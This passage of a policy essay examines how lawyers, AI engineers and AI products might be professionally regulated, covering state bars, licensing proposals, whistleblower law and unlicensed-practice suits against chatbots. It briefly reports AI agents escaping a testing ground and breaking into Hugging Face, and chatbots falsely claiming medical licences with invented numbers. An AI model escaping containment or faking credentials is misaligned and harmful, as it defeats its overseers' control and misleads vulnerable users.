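The department filed that suit on 13 May 2026. It argues that the Constitution bars local disciplinary authorities from regulating the federal government, discriminating against it or interfering with its internal deliberations. PBS News' *Justice Department challenges efforts to sanction Trump administration lawyers in new lawsuit* reported that the department also accuses the authorities of bias, claiming they treated Clark more harshly than a former FBI lawyer who had admitted doctoring an email in the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign.

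Twenty states want the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that regulating lawyers is a state power and that government lawyers are not exempt, according to JURIST's *20 states urge federal court to dismiss Trump administration suit* (2026). Fifteen other states have sided with the department. The docket showed no ruling by 25 November.

The department also proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 5 March that would let the attorney general review any complaint about a current or former department lawyer's official work before the state bar does. The department would ask the bar to suspend its investigation and would tell its staff not to give the bar any non-public information in the meantime. If the bar refused to wait, the department would take "appropriate action" to stop it from interfering.

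The Justice Department argues that it should review complaints against its lawyers before state bars do. It says political activists have used complaints to punish government lawyers for unpopular work, and the fear of a complaint could discourage others from representing the government vigorously. It also says that it has access to privileged material that a state bar cannot see, and that its Office of Professional Responsibility has 50 years' experience of such cases. According to the department, most bars already wait for that office to finish, and they could still suspend or disbar a lawyer after the department had found a violation.

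The legal dispute is about the McDade Amendment, a 1998 law that makes federal prosecutors and other Justice Department lawyers subject to state ethics rules "to the same extent and in the same manner" as other lawyers in the state. The department argues that the law requires the same rules but not the same enforcers, citing a clause that tells the attorney general to "assure compliance". The Campaign Legal Center (2026) replies that Congress passed the law because of problems with self-policing, and that the proposal would therefore do the opposite of what Congress intended.

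Other critics object to how the rule would work. The Brennan Center's *Opposition to the Department of Justice's Proposed Rule Regarding State Bar Complaints* warns that the attorney general could dictate the timing and scope of the bars' investigations. NOBC, the national organisation of lawyers who prosecute misconduct for the bars, points out that the department punishes a lawyer only for breaking a clear standard intentionally or recklessly, so a careless breach of a state rule might pass its review. By contrast, America First Legal's *Comment Urging DOJ To Strengthen Proposed Rule* (2026) argues that the proposal does too little to protect government lawyers.

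The wording of the proposed rule supports its critics more than its defenders. It sets no deadline for the department's review and leaves unclear whether a bar may go ahead after the department has cleared a lawyer. The reviewing office is also short-staffed. *DOJ Is Out of Control. Congress Can Start Fixing It Now* (Miller and Trivedi, 2026), an opinion piece by two advocates of stricter oversight, puts the office's full-time staff at 18, down from 29. Complaints against department officials rose by more than half in two years, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*.

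State bars have not been especially eager to discipline Justice Department lawyers. The department itself says that most bars take no further action when it refers one of its lawyers to them. Miller and Trivedi complain that Florida's bar refused to investigate a sitting attorney general and that New York sent complaints back to the department.

The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026, but the dispute had widened. In November the acting deputy attorney general told staff to stop citing ABA rules in their work, according to a Bloomberg Law report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ urges 'extreme caution'* (2026).

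### What a lawyer at an AI company could do

An AI company cannot use the department's constitutional arguments, so state bars have much clearer authority over its lawyers. Federal rules known as Part 205 also apply to some lawyers for companies that are publicly listed or have filed to register securities. The rules therefore applied to Anthropic's securities lawyers from the time the company filed for its offering, before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta have been listed for years. A private developer that has neither registered securities nor filed to do so is generally outside the rules.

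Suppose a securities lawyer works in San Francisco for a publicly traded frontier developer. The company claims in its latest system card that its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and she is drafting an annual report to the SEC that repeats the figure. An engineer sends the lawyer test results in which one common method of evasion succeeded three times in ten. The company had left those attempts out of the 99% calculation.

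Part 205 covers the lawyer because she is working on an SEC filing. A colleague who checked only the system card might not be covered, but he would still have duties under state ethics rules.

She next has to decide whether the results are credible evidence of a material violation. To break securities law, a false safety claim has to matter to a reasonable investor, and a fraud case generally also requires proof that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. Investors might well care about this claim, because a failed safeguard could drive away customers or bring in regulators. The claim might also breach SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Part 205 extends to violations "similar" to securities offences, but it is unsettled whether that includes a breach of an AI safety law.

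If she concludes that a violation is reasonably likely, she must take the results to the chief legal officer. Even if the SEC never hears of this, the company would struggle to use SB 53's good-faith defence if it repeated the figure after that officer had seen the results.

The chief legal officer asks the safety team about the omitted attempts, and the team replies that they involved an older version of the model. The officer is not an engineer and may be unable to judge that answer. An outside law firm might advise that the 99% figure is defensible. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, but AI developers have no agreed method for calculating how often a safeguard works, so a developer will usually have an arguable defence.

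If she still thinks the response is inadequate, she must go to the independent directors. They may well correct the figure, since shareholders could sue them for ignoring a written warning. If they do nothing, she must explain her objection and must not help the company file a statement she knows is fraudulent. She might have to resign.

She could say very little outside the company. California requires lawyers to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril" to themselves. The main exception lets her reveal what is necessary to prevent a crime she reasonably believes is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. Publishing a misleading percentage is probably not such a crime.

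The ABA's model rule is broader: it allows disclosure to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury, whether or not there is a crime. Its official commentary gives the example of a client who has discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. Even this rule would be a poor fit for a weak AI safeguard, which only raises the chance that some unknown person will succeed in hurting people.

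The SEC is the one outside body she could plausibly tell. Part 205 would let her disclose information to the SEC to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury, but California's confidentiality rules have no matching exception. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2003) provides that Part 205 prevails where it conflicts with state rules. A cautious lawyer could answthat the rules don't conflict, because she can obey both by staying silent. Washington's state bar raised a similar doubt in 2003. The SEC's general counsel insisted that the federal rule prevailed, but she would be risking her licence by relying on that view.

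The lawyer could not safely give the test results to a journalist, a watchdog group or an outside evaluator such as METR, and it is unclear how far the whistleblower protections for AI staff would help her if she did. At a private developer she would have even fewer options. California's ethics rules would generally require her to alert the company's higher authorities, but only if she *knew* that someone there was breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury.

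All of this depends on the engineer, who had no professional duty to send her the results in the first place.

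## Could the people who build frontier AI be licensed?

A licence could give that engineer such a duty, and a reason to keep to it if her manager objected. At present, a frontier developer may hire anyone to train, test or release a model. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine.

### Sharma's proposal

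Under Sharma's plan, building commercial AI products would legally require a licence from a federal board. American states usually run their own licensing boards, but she prefers a national one because AI products cross borders easily. The board would include members of the public as well as engineers.

The board would first have to decide who counts as an AI engineer. Sharma would leave the definition to the board rather than put it in the statute, so that it can change with the technology. She is sure it should cover people who train models, and thinks it probably covers people who configure them. She leaves open whether it should cover people who compile training data or test models. Researchers in labs and open-source contributors would not need a licence. Sharma compares them to doctors who do laboratory research and don't treat patients.

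Applicants would have to prove their competence. Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, leaves the board to choose between a particular degree, an exam and some years of experience as proof. She also wants AI degrees to require courses in safety, security or ethics, which very few do.

The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma would model these on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, drafting criteria and testing them in the field, and the public could comment on the result. She finds the existing guidance for AI engineers "threadbare" by comparison.

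Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, and the board could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke their licence, much as medical boards do. Sharma accepts that medical boards punish too little. She suggests funding the AI board properly, making its disciplinary process transparent, and perhaps giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law.

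People harmed by a badly built product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with her. The court would judge her by customary care, meaning what competent members of the profession do. Expert witnesses would describe that practice to the jury, which could not substitute its own idea of what was reasonable. This standard would protect an engineer who followed accepted practice and still got a bad result, or who held a minority view shared by responsible experts. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

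She thinks this would give engineers power against their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean neglecting them. Similarly, if the profession banned the open release of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to publish one. The company could be liable too, so its managers would have a reason not to ask. Unhappy engineers could also take their licences to another employer, or show them to investors and start their own companies.

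Sharma also expects engineers to win the right to share safety information outside the company, which is the least convincing part of the proposal. Her precedent is that the American Medical Association condemned doctors who kept new techniques to themselves, and the law then stopped holders of patents on surgical procedures from enforcing them against other doctors. But patents are already public, while a developer's test results are often trade secrets. A licence would not entitle an engineer to reveal them unless the statute expressly allowed it.

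### The case against

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has explored malpractice liability for software developers, doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and its members do not agree on what good practice is. Sharma replies that this is why they should professionalise. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and a new profession can begin by banning the worst practices.

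Her reply is convincing for basic errors. She describes the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic, and cites a review of 62 models for reading chest scans that found none fit for clinical use. A competent statistician could have spotted many of the mistakes. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model will not deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon. Engineers could follow current practice to the letter and still release a dangerous model, and customary care would then protect them. Since only a few companies train such models, their habits would also become the legal standard.

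The few companies that build frontier AI employ most of the people who could sit on a licensing board or testify as experts, and many of the rest used to work at those companies or own shares in them. Britain's General Medical Council was too lenient when doctors elected many of its members, even though it oversaw a much larger profession.

A small workforce could in principle refuse together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 about being able to pace AI development. They didn't need a licence to do this, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it is weak evidence of what staff would do against their employers' wishes.

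The signatories also wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI agents do more of the engineering, licensing human engineers will cover less of the work, though a person will presumably still decide whether to release the result.

A company could also avoid a licensing law by training its model in another country and selling access at home over the internet, because a licence binds only people who work where the law applies. Congress could require a licensed engineer to approve every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. That would close much of the loophole by controlling the product, but the licensing board would still have no authority over the engineers abroad.

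Sharma's exemption for research could open another gap in domestic licensing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a testing ground, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If internal testing counts as research, the people who ran that test might not have needed licences.

Economists have long complained that licensing protects people who already have licences. A 2015 White House report concluded that strict licensing tends to raise prices, while most studies had not found that it improved quality. Sharma concedes that some licences, such as those for hair braiders, are hard to defend. But she argues that licensing companies or models would entrench the largest developers, whereas an engineer can take a personal licence to a new competitor. She is probably right that personal licences would do less to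 entrench those developers. A licence would also cost very little compared with training a frontier model, so fees and exams would not keep newcomers out. A greater danger is that engineers from the established companies would write rules that suit their employers.

### The licence that software engineers did not want

Software engineers have already debated much of this question. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license them. At the time, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was working with the IEEE Computer Society, the other main professional body in the field, to establish software engineering as a profession. In 1999 the ACM's council decided that it could not support licensing, and in 2000 the ACM left the joint project because the project had become too closely tied to licensing.

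The ACM considered licensing premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. There was no agreed body of knowledge that would let an examiner identify people who could build safe systems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in software safety who studied the question for the association, also thought the existing engineering licence was a poor fit. Its exams covered physical sciences that many programmers never use and included very little about software. Such a licence could exclude good programmers and give the public false confidence in those who passed.

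The IEEE Computer Society carried on, working with the Texas board and two other engineering groups to develop a software version of the Principles and Practice of Engineering exam, which American engineers take to become licensed. Ten state licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The exam was first offered in 2013.

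Few people took the software engineering licensing exam. By early 2018 it had attracted 81 candidates in five sittings, according to NCEES, the national council that runs the exams, and only 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting. The council reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017 the software exam had 15, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). In February 2018 the council's directors voted to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting.

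Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, said that if the state boards did not regulate software engineering, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". Texas and many other states also exempt engineers from licensing if they work on their own employer's products, which covers most professional programmers. A programmer could therefore pass the exam and have no more right to do her job than a colleague who had not taken it.

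The ACM's doubts about whether a licence would improve software remain untested, because so few people ever held one. The main lesson for AI is that a law copying the Texas exemption for employees would exempt nearly everyone at OpenAI or Google. Sharma's mandatory licence would cover them, but those companies would have good reason to lobby for the exemption.

### Antitrust limits on self-regulation

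Even a mandatory licence would need some safeguards against misuse by the profession itself. American antitrust law forbids competitors to band together to shut out rivals, and a licensing board run by practitioners can look a lot like that.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of whom were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shops began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the businesses stopped whitening teeth. The FTC charged the board with breaking antitrust law, and the board replied that it was immune as a state agency.

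In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against the board. It held that when a "controlling number" of a regulatory board's members are active in the market it regulates, the board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor from outside the market must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not just have the authority to, and must be able to veto or change them.

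A state AI board dominated by engineers from frontier developers would face the same problem if it ordered a cheaper rival to stop work. Sharma proposes a board with as many non-practising members as practising ones. That might not be enough, since the court did not say a controlling number had to be a majority. However, her board would be federal, and the ruling is about states. Congress could exempt a federal board from antitrust law or write its own form of supervision into the statute.

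Her wider argument is that engineers should regulate themselves because officials lack the expertise to do it, but supervising officials would need much of that expertise to review the substance of the engineers' decisions.

A private association has even less protection from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that forbade members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. If an association of AI engineers barred its members from working on models above a certain size, a court would probably reject that rule too, however sincere the association's reasons. A duty to report test results honestly would be much easier to defend, because it does not limit what anyone may build or sell.

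### What protects a dissenting researcher now

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. None held a licence or could appeal to a professional tribunal. The company said "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

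The researchers give a different account. ABC News reported that Korbak said he learned he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they warned that its handling of the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

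OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have good security reasons for keeping that secret, but it could also use a confidentiality policy to get rid of people who were too candid with an evaluator. OpenAI investigated the case, judged it and imposed the punishment itself, whereas a professional tribunal could have examined the documents in private and given a ruling that both sides had to take seriously.

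The law probably would not have helped the researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety organisation, and he doubted that one should, Nolan reported. He took no position on whether OpenAI was right to fire them.

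SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to employees who report to an approved recipient. Under the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to silence the safety staff the act calls "covered employees". A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons unrelated to her report. A judge can order protection for her while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up.

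The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whoever makes a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors on reports at least quarterly. Executives accused in a report are left out of that briefing. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" when insiders called for better protection in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

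SB 53 protects only some of the people who might report a danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that "covered employee" could mean most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected if they report a breach of the law, but not if they report a danger that is still legal. Developers often use contractors to test models, but contractors have no protection because the legislature removed them from the bill in a late amendment, according to the California State Assembly. Outside evaluators have no protection either.

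The researcher must also judge whether the risk is large enough to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is hard to apply to a danger that has never happened. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law has no such threshold and can cover harm to one person. If a researcher files an anonymous report in good faith but without reasonable cause, and her employer identifies her, she may have no claim under SB 53's section on catastrophic risks. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit and an injunction probably matters more to a large developer.

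The EU's whistleblower directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on her report in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In the United States, a researcher who goes public mostly has to rely on her employer not to retaliate, though publicity can still have political effects. In September 2026 lawmakers called for new AI rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about his fears of losing control of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

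### One named person who has to sign

Whistleblower laws protect people who choose to speak up, but other industries require a particular person to do so. That approach needs far fewer licences than Sharma's plan.

Sharma hints at licensing in her article when she suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should bear the same responsibility as an engineer who seals a design. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, after an engineer had approved an unsafe design change. The engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it.

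European medicines law has a well-developed system for making qualified individuals responsible for a product's release. Under a 2001 EU directive, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, normally with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years' practical experience. She must certify that each batch of a medicine complies with the law and with the terms on which regulators authorised it. Without her certificate, the company may not sell the batch. The rule also covers imports, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its factory abroad. If she fails in her duties, national authorities can take action against her and may suspend her while the case is open.

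Refusing to sign stops the batch, but the directive puts no general duty on her to report her employer. British pension law does impose a duty to report. The trustees of a pension scheme that promises a set income must appoint a named actuary, who estimates whether the scheme has enough money to pay. If she cannot certify that the calculation of what the scheme owes follows the rules, she must report this to the Pensions Regulator. She must also report other serious breaches of pension law, and under the Pensions Act 2004 a report does not break her duty of confidentiality. When she resigns or the trustees remove her, she must state whether the circumstances affect the scheme's members, a requirement close to the "noisy withdrawal" that American lawyers resisted.

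Such duties can produce too many reports. In the early years of the British system, many reports concerned minor breaches such as late contributions, which made it harder for the regulator to find the serious ones. A reporting duty for AI would need a short list of events that trigger a report.

A Qualified Person compares a batch of medicine with a specification that a regulator has approved. But a frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and nobody can yet specify what a safe model is. An expert therefore could not honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, but could certify that the developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results in full.

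### How it could work for one release

Suppose the developer in the lawyer's example is about to release its model. The draft system card contains the 99% claim, and the engineer still has the test results that cast doubt on it.

Under a new law, a named person must certify any frontier model before its developer sells it or puts it into wide use inside the company. The developer has chosen an experienced evaluator for the role, and the regulator has checked her qualifications and put her on a public register. She has no shares in the company, and her bonus does not depend on the release date. The law gives her access to every test result and lets any employee or contractor bring evidence to her without fear of dismissal.

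Six weeks before the release, she receives the test plan. It lists the tests the company's framework requires and the model version each test will use. Fixing the plan early makes it harder to drop a test later because its result was unwelcome.

When the results arrive, she must answer four factual questions in her certificate. Did the company test the version it will release? Does the system card report every test in the plan, including the failures? Are the safeguards that passed the tests switched on in the product? Do the results meet the company's own conditions for release? She must also attach any written objection from the staff who did the work.

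The engineer sends her the missing results. The safety team tells her what it told the lawyer, that they came from an older version of the model. Unlike the lawyer, she is qualified to judge that answer, and she asks the team to repeat the attack on the final version. The attack succeeds in two of ten attempts. She refuses to certify the 99% figure until the system card explains which attacks the figure leaves out, and the company has to decide whether a safeguard with that weakness still meets its framework.

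If the company corrects the card and fixes the safeguard, the release goes ahead a few days late and the public may never hear of the dispute. If executives order her to sign anyway, she must tell the regulator within a day or two. The company can replace her, but it must notify the regulator. Her successor receives the whole file and her reasons for refusing. A later update that materially changes the model or its safeguards needs a new certificate.

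She could still fail. The company pays her salary and would look for someone agreeable. A clever team could hide results from her, although the engineers involved would be breaking the law. Executives might also use her signature to shift the blame to her. The power to suspend her from the register and real penalties for misleading her would reduce these risks but not remove them. And if the company's framework allowed the release of a model that could help make a weapon, she would still have to certify truthfully that the company had followed the framework.

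This design would still avoid several objections to licensing everyone. It needs perhaps a few dozen qualified people, so the profession would not have to agree on how to train a model before the law could take effect. It applies to a model's release, so it would cover models trained abroad or built largely by AI agents. Small companies and university groups below the frontier would not need a certificate.

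## Can licensing boards stop an AI product that does licensed work?

Licensing AI engineers would take a new law, but every American state already reserves some work for licensed people, such as diagnosing depression or drafting a stranger's lawsuit. AI products now do some of this work, and officials have begun to apply the laws against unlicensed practice to companies whose chatbots do it.

### How the law reaches a company with no licence

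A medical board can normally threaten a doctor's licence, but a software company doesn't have one. Unlicensed practice laws address this by forbidding anyone without a licence to do work reserved for licence holders. The state only has to show that the company did the work and had no licence.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act also forbids unlicensed people to claim, through a title or in any other way, that they are allowed to practise medicine, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A false claim is much easier to prove against a chatbot than medical practice is, because the state needs little more than the transcript. To prove practice, the state might have to argue about where general health information ends and diagnosis begins.

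The remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop. A court can hold a company that disobeys one in contempt and punish it. In Pennsylvania, either the medical board or the commissioner responsible for the state's licensing boards can ask for the order. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) points out that the act does not require them to show that anyone was injured. Most private groups would have to show an injury to have standing to sue.

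Private groups can still complain to the officials who have this power. In June 2025 a coalition of 22 groups complained to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) reports that when the groups tested a popular therapy chatbot on Meta's service, it claimed to be licensed in Washington DC, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other places.

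Meta is a frontier developer, so these laws can at least be invoked against one. But eleven months later, a medical board sued only the company behind Character.AI.

### Pennsylvania against Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create fictional characters and chat with them, and has more than 20 million users a month. An investigator for Pennsylvania's Department of State searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty and tired, and it mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

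The chatbot also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case continued. The suit came from the work of a task force of 12 state employees who look for chatbots posing as professionals. A public complaints line had received 18 reports by May (White, *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, 2026). The department would not say who had complained about Character.AI, so nobody outside it can tell whether the consumer groups' letter contributed to the suit.

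Character Technologies replies that users create the characters for entertainment, and that it tells people in each chat to treat everything as fiction. These disclaimers may not help it much. Cooley warns that a state could use a disclaimer as evidence that the company knew the law.

A test by the Consumer Federation of America's coalition also weakens the argument that users are responsible for the characters. The coalition created a "trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in the description that it was unlicensed, but the chatbot still claimed a North Carolina licence and supplied a number. In that test, at least, the false claim came from the company's model.

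The fiction defence is stronger when a user sets up the pretence. Spotlight PA, a non-profit newsroom, repeated the state's test on other popular companion and role-playing services. Chatbots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). The Replika character at first declined to give advice and suggested seeing a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Kindroid said its model makes up a licence number as it would any other detail to suit a role.

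In the same test, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The leading developers can evidently avoid this offence without much trouble.

The suit may have influenced at least one competitor. Replika told Spotlight PA that it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns the suit had raised, but did not say what those measures were. The other four companies announced no changes.

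Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that they would want any buyer to remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers, among other things. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report by the small news site Bot Mutiny, says their notice described the Pennsylvania case as an allegation. This suggests that no court had yet ordered the company to remove such characters.

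Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing health and safety rules, provided they are not trying to collect money. Pennsylvania's request for an injunction can therefore probably proceed. The larger difficulty is that Character.AI may soon no longer own the platform. The company announced in early December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for it, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Pennsylvania may have to persuade a judge that an order should bind the new owner, or sue again.

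The sale also shows why it matters whether a "therapist" is real. In tests by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep whatever a user shared "just between you and me". But the bankrupt company included users' private conversations among the assets it offered for sale or licence, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). A licensed therapist could lose her licence for breaking such a promise.

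### Utah's medical board against Utah

Utah's medical board wanted to stop a product that the state had authorised. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company for up to 12 months. The office needs the consent of the agency that enforces the rule, which in medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing.

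On 6 January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic's AI may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day prescription renewals for nearly 200 common drugs. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

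In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. (An Associated Press story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), dates the letter to March.) The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without those checks, it said, a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

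The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the AI had to ask about side effects, allergies and other drugs. Officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that the board had broken the spirit of the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

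The state had the stronger argument about immediate danger, since a doctor was checking everything. It was less convincing about what would happen once doctors no longer did. Listing the questions an AI must ask does not show that it acts correctly on the answers. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania who does not oppose AI prescribing, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

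The early data are mildly encouraging. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents about three months in. The State of Utah's slides for the board report that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

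The dispute did not slow Utah down. The state had signed an agreement with Legion Health for psychiatric prescription renewals before the board wrote (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, 2026), and by October it had five clinical pilots. One of them, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can diagnose mild acne and write the first prescription. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

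All three companies have to pass through stages in which doctors check less and less.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews drugs for chronic conditions | Renews some psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels |
| First stage | A physician approves every renewal beforehand | A physician approves the first 250 beforehand and must agree with over 98% | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
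| Second stage | A clinician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with over 99% | Physicians review weekly, once they agree with at least 95% and the AI has missed no automatic stops |
| Third stage | Random samples | Random monthly samples | Monthly samples of at least 10% |

Nolla's AI starts treatments, which is harder than renewing them, yet it must meet a lower agreement rate than Legion's. The state could reasonably answer that a mistake with an acne cream does less harm than a mistake with an antidepressant.

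The medical board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and comments on new proposals, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The board can now advise earlier, but it still cannot veto a pilot. The office also tightened Doctronic's agreement. The AI must now complete 250 renewals within each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before it can move to the second stage. Two drugs came off the list, although neither was a blood thinner. The office does not credit the board with any of these changes.

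Utah still has some control over who prescribes. Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human physician, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the usual professional standards still apply to her. Patients can sue as before. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), restrains only the licensing division, so other parts of the state can still act. The physician may be the strongest safeguard in the later stages, when she will be answerable for prescriptions she did not read before they went out and will therefore have a strong reason to insist that the AI is good enough.

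### Nippon Life against OpenAI

A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued to stop sales of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. In January 1999 a federal judge banned its sale in Texas, ruling that the program amounted to unlicensed practice of law. Within months the state legislature exempted software that clearly tells buyers it is not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban.

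*Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI* applies the same theory to a frontier developer, but the claimant is a private company. The insurer sued in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It says that a woman who had settled a disability claim against it asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer, and then used ChatGPT to write many filings to try to reopen the case. It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the court process. It wants about $300,000 for the cost of responding to the filings and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

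Nippon Life has a harder task than Pennsylvania's medical board. It must show that OpenAI caused it a loss, even though the woman decided what to file. People may represent themselves in court and have always been able to use books and forms. The insurer will have to argue that ChatGPT differs from those because it applied the law to one person's facts, which is close to what lawyers mean by legal advice.

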